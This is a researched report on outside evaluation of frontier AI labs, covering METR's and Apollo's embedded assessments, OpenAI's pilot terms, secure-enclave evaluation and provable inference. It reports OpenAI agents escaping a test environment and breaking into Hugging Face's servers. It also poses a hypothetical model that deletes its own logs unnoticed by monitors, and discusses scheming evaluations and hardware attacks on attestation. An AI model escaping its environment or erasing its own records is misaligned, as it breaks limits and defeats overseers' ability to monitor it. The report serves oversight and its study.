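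Redactions on this scale were also new for METR. In its early 2026 study of four companies, METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. By November, METR had more access, but readers could see less of the important evidence. This may happen again, because evaluators with deeper access will find more information that a company has good reason to keep secret.

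### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay appeared in mid-September, a few days after Amodei's proposal and a month before Anthropic announced its terms.

Gyges mainly objects that METR's staff are too close to the people they would have to check. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm for a public review of its conflicts of interest.

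The second objection is that METR is small. It has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. The essay links METR to Anthropic through donors. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits that this can't be proved.

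Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges expects METR's staff to understand that they may lose their access if they cause trouble.

METR's policy answers part of the financial objection. Donations fund the organisation, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment and used most of the free tokens for data analysis. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Even if that total includes the $10 million from RAND, RAND's share is only about a seventh.

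Anthropic's published criteria require evaluators to be independent and to have expertise in testing advanced models. They shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible, but a ban on owning shares doesn't prevent friendships between evaluators and the company's staff. Expertise can also conflict with independence, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked, studied or shared offices with the people who build them.

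METR's record is better evidence than either side's description of it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was so small. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic again, over the warning threshold.

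A small team can also find real problems. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two and a half people can investigate one question about the pace of research in 11 weeks. Gyges's objection is much stronger against the job Amodei described in September, which included verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing training across the whole company. Six people can't do all of that work, and the November report doesn't show otherwise.

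Gyges therefore makes a good case that METR can't do a regulator's job and wouldn't meet the independence standards for financial auditors. The essay doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong or that METR has softened them. Its most serious accusation, that Amodei's comparison with banking was a malicious lie, goes beyond the evidence. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a "precedent" in banking. That exaggerates the similarity, but he didn't claim that METR has a regulator's powers.

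METR's public criticism doesn't prove its independence either. Outsiders can't see any criticisms it decided to leave out, and METR admitted after its study in early 2026 that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. Its November estimate was also convenient in one respect, since Amodei had already written in September that AI was speeding up its own development. A harder test would be a finding that required Anthropic to delay a profitable model. Anthropic would damage its reputation if it ended METR's access after such a finding, but no court or agency could force it to restore that access.

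## OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to his company, as Amodei had just promised for Anthropic. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. METR investigated the incident and published a detailed report in late August.

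Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface, so it couldn't examine the model's earlier development or OpenAI's controls and procedures.

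OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that builds tools for examining the inside of models).

### What each pilot will examine

Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study what Apollo calls subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

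1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the company would detect it.

Each claim needs different evidence. Training data and records of how OpenAI changed the training are relevant to the first, while the third requires logs of what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo will get for the first stage. The list includes selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo can also talk to researchers who can explain this material. It plans one report on the first claim and another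 on the other three.

METR's pilot investigates how much misbehaviour OpenAI fails to catch, a question that METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol left open. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. (Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks.) METR can sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities, but only within this run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would test the monitors.

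Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). OpenAI relies on these tests when it judges a model safe, and a deceptive model will do well on a test that can't detect deception. The pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released. They can read raw chains of thought, selected non-public tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

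A safety case is a structured argument that a company adequately manages the risks of an activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's definition requires a safety case to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks. This gives evaluators specific claims to check. OpenAI also wants them to ask whether its teams followed the conditions in the safety case.

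Goodfire's pilot, unlike the others, is meant to help OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs. Goodfire's researchers will do this by analysing the inside of models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker outside check on the company than the other three pilots.

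### The terms

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. The terms that Apollo and Transluce describe are better. The table compares what OpenAI and the evaluators have announced.

| Term | Evaluator | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Transluce | Selected models and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
| Access | Apollo | Selected models and records. Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who approach it and aren't pre-approved. |
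| Access | METR | Checkpoints and records from one training run. |
| Payment | Transluce | No fee. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. |
| Approval of staff | Transluce | OpenAI reviews and approves everyone who will work on site. |
| Redaction | Transluce | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. |
| Redaction | Apollo | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
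| Delay of publication | All four | OpenAI can request a delay. |
| Disputes | Transluce | Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's safety committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. |
| Conflicts of interest | Transluce | OpenAI can screen the on-site staff for conflicts. |
| Conflicts of interest | All four | OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. |

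The committee in the table is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls it an independent oversight committee. Evaluators can go to it without going through OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

OpenAI may have more power over redactions than the word "request" suggests. Transluce warns that redactions could limit how much of its evidence it can share, and it has to take any disagreement to people within OpenAI or on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Transluce therefore controls the wording of its report but doesn't have the final say on everything it might disclose.

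Delays are easier to justify, because a report that describes a way past a safeguard could help attackers until OpenAI fixes the safeguard. That reason is much weaker for a finding about how OpenAI trained a model last spring.

Conflict rules matter because people move between these organisations, so evaluators may be judging the work of former colleagues. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment at OpenAI. Apollo has also done several joint studies with OpenAI.

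### Unreleased models, employees' statements and refused requests

Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, so its public report will cover only assessments of released ones. This restriction is serious because, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor.

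Transluce can partly work around the rule. If one of OpenAI's tests fails to detect deception in an internal-only model, Transluce could run the same test on a released model and publish that result. This would work if the test itself is flawed, but not if only the internal model can fool it.

The ban may also end when OpenAI releases the model. In its 2025 contract excerpts, OpenAI counted a model as non-public if the company had not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. If Transluce's agreement uses the same definition, Transluce could publish its results once the model is released. But the public would then learn about a risk only after people had started using the model, and some internal models are never released.

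Under its agreement, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This attestation rule has a fair purpose, because an employee may be mistaken, repeat a rumour or describe a system that has since changed, and a public report shouldn't present such a remark as fact. But OpenAI could meet that concern by letting Apollo publish the remark as one employee's unconfirmed account, alongside OpenAI's reply. Under the rule as written, OpenAI can keep an embarrassing statement out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo has access to other evidence.

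The evaluators' main protection is being able to disclose refused requests. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. Apollo has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI therefore can't refuse access to an important record and then present the report as a full examination.

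These disclosures are most useful when they are specific. Readers learn much more from "OpenAI declined to provide monitoring logs for the week of the failure" than from "OpenAI declined some requests". Evaluators can request only records that they know or suspect exist, and they often learn about those from employees.

### One hypothetical finding

When an OpenAI engineer tells an outside evaluator about a model's behavior, what happens next depends on which of the four evaluators it is. For example, the engineer might mention over lunch that an unreleased model deleted some of its own log entries during a coding job and that the monitor raised no alarm.

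If the evaluator works for Apollo and the engineer isn't on the pre-approved list, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss the matter in substance. OpenAI then learns that the engineer wanted to talk, possibly before Apollo has learned much about the failure. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the engineer's full account but can't yet publish it. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the account, or it can look for evidence in the monitoring records if its agreed access covers that model and job.

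If OpenAI attests to an employee's account, Apollo can use it in its report, subject to any redactions. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no other evidence, the public may learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee told Apollo, but not what it was. In either case, OpenAI learns more than the public, because a request to confirm a specific incident shows that someone has talked about it, and few people may have known about it.

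Now suppose that the evaluator works for Transluce, which requests the transcripts of the coding job. If OpenAI provides them and they confirm the story, each audience would learn something different:

- **OpenAI** learns what Transluce found, because it has the right to see the report before publication.
- **The safety committee** receives the complete, unredacted findings, including those on the unreleased model.
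- **The public** learns nothing about the failure itself, because the model is internal-only. Transluce could say that a restriction had affected its conclusions.

If OpenAI refuses to provide the transcripts, the public would learn that Transluce had asked for records and OpenAI had declined. Transluce could take the refusal to the committee, which might get OpenAI to change its mind. If OpenAI cooperates and Transluce confirms the failure, the public could hear nothing about it. Only the committee could press OpenAI to fix the problem with full knowledge of what happened, and outsiders could not check whether it did.

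### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics say none of this is the employee-like access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the evaluators' access is very narrow and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can ask any colleague a question and see what other teams are worried about, which is how people find problems they weren't looking for.

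Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme without being forced to, and he thinks it chose credible partners. But he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the September pledge. He reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilots will be a step towards fuller access.

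The evaluators agree with the critics about how much access they have. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo's complaint is more serious. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

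If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could say something useful about whether that part of training rewarded subversion. It would have little basis for judging whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, or whether OpenAI would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access. But Meinke was able to make his complaint public less than three weeks after the announcement, so Apollo's right to discuss its limits seems to work in practice.

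OpenAI says it matches access to what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't pre-approved and seek official statements about things they learn informally.

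These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot. An evaluator checking one claim about one training run may not need the whole company's messages, and each additional system an outsider can enter adds another risk of a leak. But these arguments don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of ongoing access, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Matching access to a particular question also assumes that OpenAI and the evaluator already know which questions matter, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that they may not. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that broader access is possible.

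### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's restrictions on talking to employees are more worrying because the company had reportedly fired three members of its safety team a few weeks earlier. Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sinkewicz (2026) relayed on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

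OpenAI has said little about what the three fired safety researchers did. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It describes three quite different cases:

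- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter argues that he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing as the investigation went on. ABC News reports that he was told he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.
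- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also say OpenAI never asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared.

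Only Korbak's case directly concerns METR, so it is misleading to say that OpenAI fired all three for leaking to METR. The two sides mainly disagree about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they followed the norms of the time and some policies were still being written. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they have an interest in defending themselves, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing more confidential information. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the investigation's findings.

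The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three. An engineer who knows that a colleague was fired over how he communicated with METR, but not what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. Korbak and his colleagues warned of this effect and asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the risks of letting AI companies oversee themselves.

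The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. METR is still one of the four evaluators. The access is narrower than Altman promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

The list of pre-approved employees partly gives the researchers what they asked for, since people on it know that they may talk to Apollo. But it makes things harder for employees who aren't on it. One who is worried about a model can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and may decide to keep quiet. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, but it won't know about employees who never came forward.

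## Inspecting a model without revealing its secrets

Evaluators who work inside a company see its secrets, so the company restricts whom they may talk to and what they may publish. Another approach is to let evaluators test a model on a machine that hides the weights from them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from 2026, combines three parts for this purpose:

1. a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, where the model runs
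2. a standard interface that returns analytical signals, such as activations, but no raw weights
3. a controlled exit, which checks and limits everything that leaves the enclave

According to the proposal, the enclave hardware is ready for production use, but the interface is still a design that someone has to build and test.

An enclave can also protect the evaluator's secrets. A developer that sees the test questions might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside evaluation protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

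### The enclave and remote attestation

The owner of an ordinary cloud server can read whatever its customers' programs hold in memory, and can also run a different program from the one a customer requested and return false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave makes both much harder. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The maker also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so anyone who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

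Encryption is no help if the program inside the enclave sends the data out. Remote attestation lets the evaluator and the developer check from a distance which program is running:

1. The makers of the enclave software publish its source code in a form that always produces exactly the same program file when someone builds it.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
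3. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes, which proves that the report is new.
4. The evaluator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the program built from the published source.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator sends its test questions through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

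Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the program includes a remote log-in service, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and change the code. So someone has to read the source code. The lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, are secret, so both sides have to trust the chip maker for those.

The evaluator and the developer may each have code they don't want to show the other. Trask and colleagues' method lets each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave.

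### Signals without weights

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a similar system. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how an evaluator could use it to record activations, steer the model and calculate gradients. If the model uses only a few of its component networks for each token, the evaluator could also see which ones it had used.

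An evaluator looking for deception, for example, might have the system fit a probe to the activations. The activations would stay in the enclave, and the evaluator would receive only the probe's accuracy. This also greatly reduces the amount of data sent. The accuracy figure takes up a few bytes, whereas a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces 2 megabytes of activations per token, or 2 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

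Pour Demain tried part of this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using an open-source tool from AISI that copies out activations. Enclave protection slowed the work by 33 to 38 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use of a model. A graphics processor normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but the tool turns this off because it has to intervene at each layer. As a result, many more messages pass between the main processor and the graphics processor, and the enclave encrypts all of them.

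These percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself, which was larger. In one set of timings, a run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool and the enclave. Even a fivefold slowdown is acceptable for a test that lasts a few days. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, but they published enough detail for readers to see where the time went. Phala, another vendor, found that the penalty can be larger on newer chips. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on one Nvidia processor and about 26 percent on the much faster B300, because the encrypted connection had not sped up with the rest of the system.

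### How much could leak through the exit

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If the exit lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day, copying the whole model takes

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 2,000 days

or about five and a half years. Disguising the data doesn't get around this limit. For example, an evaluator who recorded what goes into and comes out of one of the model's matrices for enough tokens could work out the matrix by solving linear equations, without ever seeing a weight. But the records would take up at least about as much space as the matrix, so stealing the model this way would be no faster.

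Developers already use this kind of limit against thieves. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic caps the data leaving its servers. They add that AI services now produce around a terabyte of text a day, which is hard to cap because customers are waiting for it. A thief who controlled all that text could in principle send out the 2-terabyte model in two days. An enclave serving one evaluator can have a much stricter limit.

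The figure of 2,000 days still overstates the safety, because much smaller leaks can do serious damage.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 2,000 days |
| A compressed copy, at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 500 days |
| About 170 million words of the model's writing | 1 gigabyte | 1 day |
| A ten-page description of the architecture | 30 kilobytes | 3 seconds |

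The compressed copy would work somewhat less well than the original but still be valuable. A rival could also use the model's writing for distillation, training its own model on it. The most useful facts about how the developer trained the model might fit in an email, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Evaluators can also remember secrets, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

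A daily limit therefore protects the weights well but the smaller secrets hardly at all. Protecting those secrets requires controlling what kind of information leaves. For instance, the exit could release only a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for each test. Each score carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, so 10,000 scores carry at most about 8 kilobytes. This is much safer, but a dishonest evaluator could still use 8 kilobytes to smuggle out a short description of the architecture. Evaluators would also have trouble explaining a surprising result using only scores.

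### Pilots that people have run

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early test from 2024. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run approved code on each other's private data. It worked with AISI and staff from Anthropic. Neither side had anything to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the test questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The test showed that the parts could work together, and it also showed which security features were missing.

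*Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype that ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves and got the expected results at 2.2 times the cost of using an ordinary processor. Its design would also publish attested results in a public registry, so that users could check whether the model they were talking to had passed.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first pilot with real secrets on both sides, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI, ran one test with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another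 with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

PySyft managed the procedure. One side starts an enclave and both sides check its attestation. They upload the model, the prompts and their code, and the enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it. The side that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

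Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection:

- Rewriting Google's model software to use only open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect.
- Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild the identical file because the process uses Google's private signing keys.
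- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so AVERI's assurance that Google couldn't read the prompts depended heavily on Google. There is no sign that Google looked at them, and the arrangement was still better than typing the questions into Google's ordinary service. But the "cryptographic guarantees" that Trask and colleagues describe were weaker in this pilot than in their general design.

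The published details also show how easily small facts about a model can leak. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all its weights were in that memory at two bytes each, it has fewer than 40 billion weights.

The pilots have tested different parts of the 2026 proposal:

| Test | Secrets on both sides | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic staff, GPT-2 | No | No |
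| Pour Demain, GLM-5.1 | No | Yes |
| AVERI and Singapore, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes | No |

None of them gave white-box access to a model while keeping it secret, which is the proposal's main purpose. Google's pilots were black-box tests with better protection for the questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Trask and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to legal agreements and code review rather than the cost of computing.

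### Hardware attacks and trust in chip makers

Enclaves don't remove the need for trust. As Trask and colleagues explain, a cloud provider and a chip maker could break the protection by working together. The protection also fails if a chip's secret numbers leak or the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells to many AI developers, so an evaluator might reasonably want more than its assurances. But colluding would be a huge commercial risk for a chip maker, because banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same technology.

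Physical attacks are a more practical worry. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the stated protections of Nvidia's H100 attestation exclude sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered signing keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. With such a key, an attacker can forge an attestation report for an unprotected machine.

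The danger therefore depends on who has the machine. A physical attack could expose the evaluator's questions if the developer keeps it, or the weights, which are worth far more, if the evaluator does. A neutral data centre would have to satisfy both parties. The 2026 proposal offers three ways of deploying the system, which differ in who must trust whom, so that more developers might agree to take part. Most developers would presumably want to keep the machine. That is acceptable for many tests, since a developer would have to break into its own hardware to cheat, but an evaluator with very sensitive questions, such as a government testing for knowledge of weapons, has reason to be more careful.

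### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a perfect enclave doesn't establish whether the company gives its customers the same model it gave the evaluator. An attestation report can include a hash of the weights in the enclave, but customers normally use a different machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) explains that an evaluation may no longer be valid if the company has since modified the model. One drastic solution is a chip with the weights built into the metal, so it can run only one model. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as too restrictive for an industry that changes its models so often.

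A cryptographic proof can connect an answer to a set of weights without special hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which its security researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea:

1. The developer computes a commitment from the weights and publishes it. The commitment is a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the developer can't later substitute others.
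2. When someone sends a prompt, the developer returns the model's answer with a proof.
3. The recipient checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The check should fail if the answer came from other weights.

The recipient can do this without repeating the whole computation because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a developer says that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. Calculating *C* in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

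*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only 3*n*² multiplications, and if any entry of *C* is wrong, *C* will almost certainly fail the test. When *n* is 10,000, the checker needs 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

In this simple version, the checker has to see the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof also relies on random checks, but it hides the values so that the checker learns only whether the statement is true. Without this protection, each proof can leak a little about the weights. *Sable* (2026) presents another proof system, which doesn't yet have this protection, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The current version is therefore intended for open-weight models.

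Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor |
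| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Proof systems of this general type have often had an overhead of 1,000 times or more, so 72 is a big improvement. It is still far too expensive for every answer, but spot checks could be affordable. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to the computing bill. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of its answers, 100 randomly chosen proofs would expose it with a probability of

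1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove and can produce each proof after sending the answer.

The FlashProve team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights hidden. These proofs cover the protocol as written in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that this version, the technical paper and the code people run match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand. Constantin (2026) quotes the modest description "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

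If an evaluator tested a model under a commitment, and a customer's answer comes with a valid proof for the same commitment, the customer knows that the answer came from the tested weights. The proof doesn't show that the model is safe or that the evaluator's test was any good. A model with a hidden objective would also produce answers with valid proofs.

The same weights can also behave differently under different hidden instructions or with less time to reason. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to cover these settings, and to prove answers from commercial services without changing how they run their models. The work is at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and Song has not finished part of the argument that the proof reveals nothing.

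Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs, so they are more likely to adopt the technology than most forms of inspection. The AViD report mentions protection against insiders who might tamper with a model while it is in use. Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help verify agreements to slow AI development.

### Following unexpected leads

An evaluator using a fixed interface can answer only the kinds of question that its designers expected. Anthropic's researchers could confirm why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian because they could also check its training data. An evaluator who could see only activations might have suspected the cause but could not have confirmed it.

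The operations that McCann-Sayles and Verma list for Pour Demain's system don't include searching the training data or fine-tuning the model. These helped more than reading activations in the exercises with planted objectives. Enclaves can support both, since they can run search and training programs too. The designers of a standard interface would do well to include them, even though fine-tuning needs much more computing power and searching training data raises its own privacy problems.

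Evaluators could also write new code whenever they find something odd, but in the procedure that Google and AVERI used, both sides have to approve code before it runs. Each new test then needs another review, and the request may reveal the evaluator's suspicions to the developer, who could delay or refuse it. The approved list of operations helps because it lets an evaluator hide the details of a new test that uses only those operations.

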